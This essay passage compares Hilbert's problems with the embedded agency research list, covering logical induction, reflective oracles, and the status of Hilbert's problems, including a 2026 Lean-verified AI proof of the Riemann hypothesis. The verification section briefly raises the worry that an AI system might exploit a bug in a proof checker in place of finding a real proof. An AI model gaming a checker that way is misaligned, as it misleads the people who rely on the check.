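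The definition made it possible to prove that no program can do certain tasks. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would ever stop on that input. You could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then runs for ever if it would stop and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist. In 1947 Andrei Markov and Emil Post each proved that no program can solve a problem from ordinary mathematics that Axel Thue had stated in 1914. After that, it was natural to suspect the same of Hilbert's 10th problem.

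The American logician Martin Davis connected equations with programs through two kinds of sets of whole numbers. A set is listable if some program can print its members one by one, perhaps for ever. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation, containing a number a that you can choose, has a solution in positive whole numbers exactly when a is in the set. For example, the composite numbers are a Diophantine set because a = (x + 1)(y + 1) has such a solution exactly when a is composite. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all possible values and print a whenever the equation holds. In the early 1950s Davis conjectured the reverse, that every listable set is Diophantine.

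This was a bold guess. It implied, for instance, that some polynomial equation picks out the prime numbers. It would also settle the 10th problem, in four steps:

1. Number all the programs. The numbers of those that eventually stop form a listable set, because you can run all the programs in parallel and print each one's number when it stops.
2. If Davis is right, some polynomial equation has a solution exactly when program number a stops.
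3. A process of the kind Hilbert wanted could decide whether that equation has a solution, and so whether program a stops.
4. No program can decide this for every a, so Hilbert's process does not exist.

The proof of the conjecture took two decades. Davis almost at once proved a version with one extra logical clause. In 1960 he and Hilary Putnam removed the clause, but they had to let unknowns appear as exponents and to assume an unproved statement about prime numbers. Julia Robinson removed the need for that assumption, and the three published the result together in 1961. The remaining step was to express exponentiation, the relation a = bᶜ, by a polynomial equation. Robinson had already shown that it would be enough to find one equation connecting two numbers u and v so that u is always less than vᵛ but, for any fixed k, is sometimes greater than vᵏ.

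Number theorists had studied many equations with two parameters, but none had the property Robinson needed. Matiyasevich started on the 10th problem in 1965, as a second-year student in Leningrad. His adviser told him to try something else, arguing that the Americans' approach could not work because it had not worked already. In 1970 Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers to find the equation Robinson needed, which showed that the answer to Hilbert's question was no.

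So premise 2 is too strong. Mathematicians agreed on what the 10th problem asked, and worked on particular equations, for 36 years before its central term was defined. They needed the definition only because the answer turned out to be negative. Matiyasevich writes in his book on the problem that a direct proof of unsolvability needs a way to survey all conceivable methods. With the definition, mathematicians could also ask the same question about other kinds of number. SciLogs' *Hilbert's 10th Problem and the Limits of Computation* describes the version for fractions as one of the biggest open problems in the area.

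### From colliding balls to flowing water

The 6th problem was much less exact at the start. Hilbert had recently given geometry a new set of axioms, and he asked mathematicians to do the same for the parts of physics in which mathematics matters, beginning with probability and mechanics. No theorem could complete this task, and the Simons Foundation expects the search for solid mathematical foundations for physics never to end. But work on two parts of the problem has produced exact results.

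Andrey Kolmogorov supplied the axioms for probability in 1933. He treated an event as a set of possible outcomes, and required that no probability be negative and that the set of all possible outcomes have probability 1. He also required that, if no two events in a finite or infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Gorban and Karlin (2013), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, call this part of Hilbert's programme "essentially fulfilled". The axioms don't settle what a probability is. Some people interpret it as a long-run frequency and others as a degree of belief, but both use the same theorems. A formalisation can succeed while the philosophical argument about the original notion continues.

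The second part took longer. Ludwig Boltzmann had explained gases by the collisions of their atoms, and Hilbert wanted mathematicians to work out properly the "limiting processes" that lead from atoms to the motion of continuous matter. Boltzmann's 1872 equation describes how many atoms have each velocity at each place, without tracking individual atoms. It assumes that the velocities of two atoms about to collide are statistically independent. To justify the equation, you would like to prove that this assumption becomes accurate for a box of N hard balls of diameter ε as N grows and ε shrinks.

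But this isn't yet an exact question, because it doesn't say how fast the balls should shrink as their number grows. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) write in *Hilbert's sixth problem* that it took some time to turn this step into a concrete mathematical question, and they credit Harold Grad with doing so. A ball that crosses the box sweeps out a tube with a cross-section proportional to ε², so the number of other balls it hits is proportional to N × ε². If this product shrinks to zero, the balls stop colliding, so Grad kept it constant. The exact question is then whether Boltzmann's equation becomes accurate as N grows and ε shrinks with N × ε² fixed.

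Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that it does, but only for a very short time. In a gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the average time between a particle's collisions is about a billionth of a second (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics*), and Lanford's theorem covers a small fraction of that. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the theorem to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution. The main difficulty was that particles that have already collided may collide again, and are then no longer independent. Deng, Hani and Ma divided the time into short intervals, drew the possible histories of collisions as diagrams, and cut the diagrams into small pieces to show that histories with many repeated collisions contribute very little.

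In 2025 they proved a version for a box whose opposite sides are joined, so that a ball leaving on one side comes back on the other. Using this and earlier results on how Boltzmann's equation behaves as collisions become more and more frequent, they derived the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, from Newton's laws.

The theorem covers only an extremely thin gas. The total volume of the balls is proportional to N × ε³, which is the fixed number N × ε² times ε, so it shrinks to zero as ε does. The 2025 result also assumes a smoothness that shock waves lack. Bodineau and colleagues say that the direct route to the equations for real fluids, without assuming low density, is far from being understood. For particles that act on each other at any distance, rather than only when they touch, they call even the step to Boltzmann's equation "fully open".

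Deng and colleagues say they have completed the programme Hilbert suggested, while the Clay Mathematics Institute, in *Yu Deng*, calls the derivation of large-scale laws from small-scale models "essentially unsolved". The statements are compatible because Deng and colleagues mean only the route through Boltzmann's equation, and the institute means the whole subject.

This history counts against premise 1. Hilbert worked out the basic idea for the second step, from Boltzmann's equation to fluids, decades before Grad turned the first step into a definite question. People made progress on the 6th problem before they agreed on what it was, and working that out was part of the progress.

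### Betting on theorems

Kolmogorov's axioms are also the source of logical uncertainty, a problem on the embedded agency list. Under the axioms, an event cannot be more probable than anything it implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. You would therefore have to be at least as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. This means the axioms can't describe someone who is unsure of the digit because they haven't worked it out yet.

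Garrabrant and colleagues write that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, which is also the obstacle that holds up the rest of the list. The usual approach was to list properties that a good reasoner should have. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) collects twelve from several decades of philosophy and logic. For example, a reasoner who can't predict the digits of π should give each late digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. Its beliefs should become logically consistent in the long run. It should also expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones.

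They then found one criterion that delivers all twelve. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market and has four ingredients:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price of a sentence is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true, and a share in it is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
- A deductive process is a slow theorem prover, which adds to its stock of proved sentences day by day.
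- A trader is a strategy that looks at each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell.
- A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could ever lose but no limit to what it could gain. Each day, its holdings are valued in every way that is still consistent with what the theorem prover has established.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. (Polynomial time means that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

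Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. A trader can sell these shares for 30 cents and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If it keeps its stakes small enough to survive a run of bad luck, its winnings grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must approach ten cents. The same argument applies to any other pattern that a fast program can detect. If the price of a sentence kept swinging up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must also settle down.

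Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process there is an algorithm that meets the criterion. They designed the algorithm only to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, and the other ten of the twelve properties follow. This is good evidence that they found a natural definition, though it is weaker than the evidence from the 1930s, when Church's and Turing's definitions turned out to agree on exactly which functions a program can calculate. But two markets can both meet the logical induction criterion and disagree about a sentence on any given day. A market will still meet the criterion even if you change its prices on the first million days to anything you like.

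That freedom reflects the main weakness of the result, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The algorithm also wastes resources and has no method for choosing what to reason about. They call it "a partial solution" and "ultimately impractical". In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski still listed logical uncertainty as open, but the problem had changed, because people could now ask which of these guarantees a faster algorithm can keep.

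### Agents that predict each other

The grain of truth problem, about agents that learn to predict one another while playing a game, also became exact. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used reflective oracles, whose definition looks almost too simple.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. If M always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is less than p. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

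The freedom in the last case avoids a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always say yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were less, the oracle would always say no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. But if the probability is exactly one half, the oracle can say yes half of the time, so the program outputs 1 half of the time, as required. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that an oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

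They also showed that agents who use such an oracle to maximise their expected payoffs end up in a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is a useful check, since a new definition of agents who reason about each other should reproduce known results in game theory. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the oracles to give a general solution to the grain of truth problem. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem and added an application to agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them.

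Logical induction and reflective oracles handle self-reference similarly, by using probabilities between 0 and 1, which can be consistent where a yes-or-no answer about oneself would be contradictory. Neither result gives an agent like Emmy a complete way to reason, but both are theorems about problems that began as informal worries, so premise 3 is false for at least part of the list.

### What would settle a counterfactual?

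Logical counterfactuals have no comparable criterion. Demski and Garrabrant start with the obvious approach, ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a result B given an action A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. But an agent that knows its own program may know that it won't take A. Both probabilities are then zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

Philosophers' accounts of counterfactuals don't help much either. On David Lewis's account, for example, "if I had taken the ten dollars, I would have been richer" is true if you are richer in the most similar possible world where you took them. But if it is a theorem that your program takes the five, it takes the ten in no possible world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts are ruled out because an agent needs to reason about logical impossibilities.

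Logical uncertainty became exact because a slow theorem prover outside the reasoner could check the reasoner's guesses. In logical induction, a bet about a digit of π settles once the theorem prover reaches that digit, so a market with bad prices loses money. The same method doesn't work for bets on what each action would bring, because nothing checks guesses about actions the agent does not take. If the agent takes five dollars instead of ten, any bet on what would have happened had it taken the ten has to be called off. A trader who thinks the price of that bet is absurd can't profit from being right, and the absurd price may be why the agent never takes the ten.

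### Puzzles need a working theory

The first two premises of the argument are false as stated, but partly right. Hilbert's informal problems belonged to subjects that already had established results. In the preamble to his list, he compares a new problem, especially one from outside mathematics, to a young twig that bears fruit only if grafted carefully onto "the old stem" of such results.

Thomas Kuhn gave a fuller account of the same idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his view, scientists spend most of their careers solving puzzles inside a paradigm, which is a body of accepted theory together with solved examples that students learn to imitate. A problem is a puzzle only if there is good reason to think it has a solution and if rules limit which solutions are acceptable. Important problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, which are Kuhn's examples,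 may not be puzzles because they might have no solution, just as a jigsaw made of pieces from two boxes might have none. Before a field has a paradigm, its schools compete and each writer has to start again from the foundations.

By this standard, the 10th problem was a puzzle in 1900 even though its central term was undefined. Mathematicians had been solving such equations for two thousand years, so anyone who proposed a method could test it on the solved ones. The 6th as a whole was not a puzzle, but it had Hilbert's axioms for geometry as a model and Boltzmann's equation as a target. Grad could ask when the kinetic theory of gases holds because the theory already existed.

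The embedded agency list may not yet have a working theory behind it. The list belongs to agent foundations, the wider name for theoretical research on agents. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), a post by a self-described non-expert, says that the field is still trying to create its paradigm. Alex Altair, who works in the field, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

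The embedded agency list as a whole seems to lack an older theory to build on, but some of its problems have one. Logical induction uses a weaker form of a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used to justify ordinary probability theory. The grain of truth problem came from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had studied it in the early 1990s. In both cases the older theory supplied a standard of success and some known results. Multi-level modelling and ontological crises have nothing like this. There are theories of ideal agents, such as AIXI, but they describe agents like Alexei, and a researcher has no record of past cases against which to test a proposal about Emmy.

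Hilbert thought that nobody could treat the foundations of a science successfully without thoroughly understanding its special theories, just as an architect has to know a building's purpose in detail to lay its foundations. He might therefore have seen a further problem with the embedded agency list, which is nearly all foundations. Its special theories would be good accounts of particular embedded agents, such as a person, an animal or a trained AI system, and those are mostly missing too.

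### Momentum or fitness

The theory may be missing because none exists. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, shortly before the embedded agency series appeared. He meant the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in a line and prove theorems about it. Biologists can hardly do without evolutionary fitness, but no one can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

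If agency is like momentum, the embedded agency problems need someone to make their concepts exact, as Turing did for computation. If it is like fitness, there may be no exact criterion for a good counterfactual, just as there is no formula for a fit animal. Ngo was sceptical of the momentum view in 2018 but later came to hold something very close to it. The wiki page also reports that people disagree about what the dispute is.

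The comments on Altair's post include an earlier exchange between Ngo and a forum user called Villiam, who imagines two groups of early astronomers. One group assumes that the planets move in circles, the simplest possible shape, and sets out to measure the circles. The other says that nature is too messy for any such rule. Villiam says the heirs of the first group eventually understood the planets, even though the circles were wrong. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to formalise. If the subject were what makes people happy or what makes start-ups succeed, the first group might spend a long time on increasingly elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications, while the second made progress by experiment.

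Altair prefers the comparison with computation. He argues that Turing worked out the theory without experiments, by thinking about machines he already understood, and that researchers have just as much experience of agents. An anonymous commenter objects that computation may be an unusually tidy exception among many concepts that nobody has managed to formalise. One success can't show how common such successes are, so the comparison establishes only that an informal notion sometimes has an exact theory. Logical induction is better evidence, because it concerns part of what an agent does. But mathematicians had been formalising that part for a century, and logical induction has little bearing on choice, goals or trust.

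One can also doubt that much depends on this. A biologist who knows that fitness has no simple formula still has to avoid confused arguments about it, and exact models of simple cases help. Even if no one ever finds an equation like AIXI's for Emmy, knowing which ways of reasoning about her are incoherent could be useful. That would justify working on deconfusion, but not expecting ten solutions.

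### Formalising too soon

A field can also formalise a question too easily. The commenter on Altair's post argues that for every simplified model that captures a complex system, a million similar ones miss the point. A community that settles on the wrong model can prove theorems about it for years, and every theorem will look like progress. Agent foundations seems especially exposed to this risk, since Altair says he has never felt the need to run an experiment.

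Hilbert's list offers some support for the worry. The Simons Foundation says that his statement of the 12th problem, on extending a theorem about certain number systems, contained mistakes that probably delayed progress. But the harm was hardly permanent, since the problem still gave rise to class field theory, now an important branch of number theory.

The best reason to make a definition exact is that you can then refute it if it is wrong, while a vague idea is hard to refute. Suppose that someone in the 1920s had defined a process as a calculation built from loops, where you must fix the number of repetitions before each loop starts. This covers addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else in a textbook. But multiplication is repeated addition, taking powers is repeated multiplication, and you can continue this series of operations forever. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published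 a function based on the series. Anyone can calculate it, given enough paper, but it eventually outgrows every function that such loops can produce, so this one example would have shown that the definition was too narrow.

Research on logical uncertainty provides a real example of this. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. That year Will Sawin and Abram Demski, who later co-wrote the embedded agency list, proved that no computable method can even approximate it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this proof to show that computability, the first of their twelve properties, rules out methods that people have actually proposed. Hilbert described a similar use of impossibility in physics, where the failure to build a perpetual motion machine led people to ask what must be true if such a machine is impossible, and the answer was the conservation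 of energy.

But a refutation needs a case that people already agree on. Ackermann's function counts against the loops only because everyone accepts that you can calculate it, and astronomers could give up circles because they had measured where the planets were. Some of the embedded agency problems have such cases. Everyone agrees that an agent offered five dollars or ten should take the ten, so the five-and-ten problem can rule out a bad definition of a counterfactual. People don't agree on what an agent should do when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. One researcher could define good reasoning so that the agent betrays its copy, and another so that it cooperates. Both could prove theorems for years without either having an example that the other had to accept.

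## Recognised solutions and who grants them

An answer is correct if it is true and its proof has no gaps. Recognition depends on a community, and communities have sometimes accepted wrong answers. Two researchers who define good reasoning differently can both prove correct theorems, but neither theorem is a recognised solution while the other researcher denies that it answers the question. People can also have a correct and recognised answer without understanding why it is true well enough to explain it or use the idea elsewhere.

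Dehn's solution to the 3rd problem was correct, and mathematicians recognised and understood it within a few years. Some of Hilbert's other problems have had much odder histories.

### Keeping score

Hilbert appointed no judge for his problems, and nobody has had formal authority over them since. Mathematicians have kept track of them through surveys. In 1969 the topologist Pavel Aleksandrov edited a Soviet volume that printed Hilbert's text in Russian with commentaries by specialists. In May 1974 the American Mathematical Society held a symposium at Northern Illinois University on the mathematics that had grown out of the list. Its proceedings, published in 1976, included a set of new problems. Lipman Bers, who wrote about the 22nd problem for the symposium, thought that a solution needs continual upkeep. The Simons Foundation quotes him as saying that each generation "rethinks and reworks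 solutions discovered by their predecessors".

The foundation's own survey, from June 2026, gives every problem a status:

| Status in June 2026 | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 |
| It's complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 |

So after 126 years, fewer than a third of the problems were plainly resolved. Other counts are higher, mostly because people count differently. The foundation gives the 19th, 20th and 23rd problems a joint entry and a single verdict. On its own, the 19th has an accepted answer, because Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash independently proved in the 1950s that the solutions Hilbert asked about are as smooth as he hoped. Some mathematicians also count the 11th as solved by Helmut Hasse's work of the 1920s. Adding these two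 brings the total to nine, with no disagreement about any theorem. The 23rd, which has no endpoint, would fit better next to the 4th.

The survey is already out of date on the 8th problem, which contains both the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, but Goldbach's conjecture is still open. In the foundation's terms, the 8th now belongs with the problems resolved for some cases, which brings that group to six and leaves two unresolved.

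### An answer, a reading and a mistake

People still argue about whether the theorems that Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved about the 1st problem answer it, though nobody doubts the theorems themselves. Most mathematicians work from a standard list of axioms about which sets exist. In the late 1930s Gödel described a universe of sets in which every set can be defined from sets built earlier. All the axioms hold there, and so does Cantor's hypothesis that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The axioms therefore can't disprove the hypothesis unless they contradict themselves. In 1963 Cohen found a way to add new real numbers to a universe of sets without breaking any axiom. He added so many that sizes in between appeared, so the axioms can't prove the hypothesis either.

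Hilbert allowed that a proof of impossibility could settle a problem, but it is a stretch to say that Cantor's hypothesis was settled by showing that the standard axioms cannot prove it. Ernst Zermelo published the first version of those axioms in 1908, eight years after the Paris lecture. Hilbert was asking for a proof about the real numbers, not about what follows from axioms that nobody had written down yet. Gödel argued in 1947 that a proof of independence would not settle the question. He thought it would show that the axioms describe the sets incompletely, and that mathematicians should look for better ones.

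Some still do. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler, whose work on the problem was on the programme of the 2026 congress, proved in 2021 that one leading candidate for a new axiom implies another. Under either axiom, exactly one size lies in between, so Cantor's hypothesis would be false. But nobody can prove an axiom, so set theorists would have to decide to adopt it, and their acceptance would be part of the answer.

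The difficulty with the 5th problem is that it can be read in several ways. The theorem of Gleason, Montgomery and Zippin is about groups whose elements can be labelled, at least locally, with a fixed number of coordinates, as three numbers specify a rotation of a sphere. If the coordinates of a product depend continuously on those of its factors, you can choose new coordinates for which the dependence is differentiable. But Hilbert's heading refers to groups of *transformations*, which move the points of some space around. You can ask whether such a group must be a Lie group without assuming that it has coordinates. The Hilbert–Smith conjecture is that it must, under mild conditions. John Pardon proved this for three-dimensional spaces in 2013, but the general case is open.

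The open version seems at least as close to Hilbert's words as the solved one. The solved version may well have become the standard reading partly because it had been solved.

With the 21st problem, the community simply got it wrong. The problem is about differential equations with singular points, where the coefficients become infinite. The simplest example is

dy/dx = a·y/x,

which has the solution y = xᵃ and a singular point at 0. If x travels once around 0 in the complex plane, y comes back multiplied by e^(2πia). With several unknown functions and several singular points, a trip around each point multiplies the solutions by a matrix. Hilbert wanted a proof that you can choose the points and the matrices (so long as they fit together) and always find a matching system of Fuchsian type. In a Fuchsian system the coefficients grow no faster near a singular point than 1/x does near 0.

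Josip Plemelj published a proof in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it. He had constructed a system with the right matrices whose *solutions* grow no faster than a power of 1/x, which is a weaker condition than the one on the coefficients. He then converted it to Fuchsian type. That last step works if at least one of the matrices can be diagonalised, but it can fail otherwise. Specialists noticed the gap only in the 1980s, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found matrices that no Fuchsian system can match. (The Simons Foundation dates the counterexample to 1990.)

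For 81 years, then, the recognised solution to the 21st problem was wrong. The Soviet and American surveys both appeared during that time. A status table from 1988 would have listed the problem as resolved, as today's does, but with the opposite answer.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is almost the reverse case. Mathematicians can be surer of its answer than of almost any other on Hilbert's list, but nobody yet understands it.

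For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann suspected that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x estimates the number of primes up to x, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this estimate is never wrong by more than some constant times √x·ln x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000.

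Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Its users added a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before anyone had proved it. Their version requires every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, but only because every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the library has to assign a value to ζ(1).

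On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covered the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions. He released it without a paper, as 175,187 files of Lean code containing about 17 million lines. Alpöge said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

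A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They used four tests from a post that had appeared on a mathematicians' blog the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to match the informal one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
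2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's and obtained the same file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed that it did. This can easily go wrong. Of about 290 theorems that the company OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, Xena counts some 38 whose code doesn't even state the main result of the paper.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

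The last test matters more than it used to because in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has seen no AI system do this unless someone asked it to, but he had already written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's files. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on his university's servers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

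None of this required anyone to read the proof or talk to Alpöge. By contrast, Thomas Hales solved the last part of the 18th problem, on how densely identical spheres can fill space, in 1998 with a long computer calculation, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain. The Simons Foundation notes that formal verification took about two more decades. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as good as a proof can be.

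### What is still missing

By another standard, the AI's Riemann "proof" is hardly a proof at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof and grasp its ideas. They write that a proof is special because you can in principle check it for yourself rather than take anybody's word for it.

That criticism of Lean is somewhat unfair, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, although they then have to trust the software. Human readability is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Plemelj's argument was short and in print for decades, yet generations of experts missed the gap in it. Lean would have rejected his last step immediately, provided that he had stated the theorem for Fuchsian systems.

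Mathematicians can benefit from the new proof without understanding it. They have spent more than a century proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and they can now drop the condition. Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers, from 1976, was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. That guarantee is now unconditional.

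But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, because mathematicians wanted to know why the zeros lie on the line and so far have only a rough idea. By Alpöge's account, the proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found for a similar statement about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if the zero at each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, but Alpöge and Claude obtained the same effect by chaining together a construction called a theta lift. To handle the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, which astonished Alpöge.

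Others are trying to turn this into something people can read. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a second draft of a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but also omits the proof of a key bound. People can understand a proof faster than this. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Human experts have already unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

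The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, also separates correctness from understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Whatever happens to the prize, the hypothesis seems to have a recognised solution in the ordinary sense, because everyone had agreed on the statement beforehand and the experts who checked the proof accept it.

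Hilbert would probably not have been content with knowing only which theorems are true. The 24th problem, which he dropped from the list, asked for criteria of simplicity for proofs. In the notebook where Thiele found it, Hilbert writes that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof. He also writes that, given two proofs of a theorem, one should keep going until one has derived each from the other or can see exactly which different assumptions they use. In the printed paper, he says that rigour does not conflict with simplicity, since the effort to be rigorous often forces people to find simpler proofs.

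Proof assistants make one version of the 24th problem exact. If simpler means shorter, the simplest Lean proof is the shortest one that the checker accepts. In principle you could find it by testing every text shorter than a known proof, since there are finitely many, but there are far too many to try. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut Alpöge's proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Sernau also posted an edition for readers, which has 300,000 lines. If Hilbert wanted proofs that people can follow, length can't be all he was after, because the easier version is about four times as long.

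### Who could close an embedded agency problem?

Demski and Garrabrant give no condition that would close any of their ten problems. Failing one of their test cases, such as the five-and-ten problem, would count against a proposal, but they don't say how many cases a proposal has to pass, or which ones.

Nobody appears to track the status of the embedded agency problems either. LessWrong's topic page lists posts on the subject but includes no verdicts on them. The closest thing to an official update is the 2020 revision, which mostly added explanation.

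In practice, the people who wrote the embedded agency list have also judged whether its problems are solved. Two years after helping to invent logical induction, Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty as open. He had good reason to announce a success, so his judgment that the problem remained open is credible. But one author's opinion doesn't show that a community agrees. Few people know these problems well, and many of them have worked at MIRI.

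Older fields can judge solutions to the problems that came from them. Game theorists posed the grain of truth problem, so they can judge whether reflective oracles solve it. The open problem about copies and predictions also has roots in an older field, philosophy, but philosophers disagree about the answer. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. Someone who is very good at predicting people has put a million dollars in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Philosophers have argued about it in print since 1969. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the philosophers who answered favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. If a theory recommended taking one box, many of those experts would consider it refuted.

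Proof assistants don't get around this. Lean could check a theorem about corrigible agents just as it checked the one about the zeta function, but someone would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant by "corrigible". Xena's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to catch because everybody knows what the theorem says, but it is unclear who could find the error in a subtly wrong definition of a counterfactual.

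Even in ordinary mathematics, the statement of a formally proved theorem can be harder to trust than its proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since mathematicians already had good reason to believe the theorem and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. Embedded agency has few known results that could test its definitions in this way, apart from the Nash equilibria that reflective oracles reproduced.

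### What the reviewers thought

Outsiders have tried to judge work of this kind at least once. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, was considering a grant to MIRI and found its work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it set up a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best. All of them belonged to the research agenda from which most of the embedded agency list later came. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, counts twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them technical advisers to the funder and eight outside experts, and replies to their reviews of three papers.

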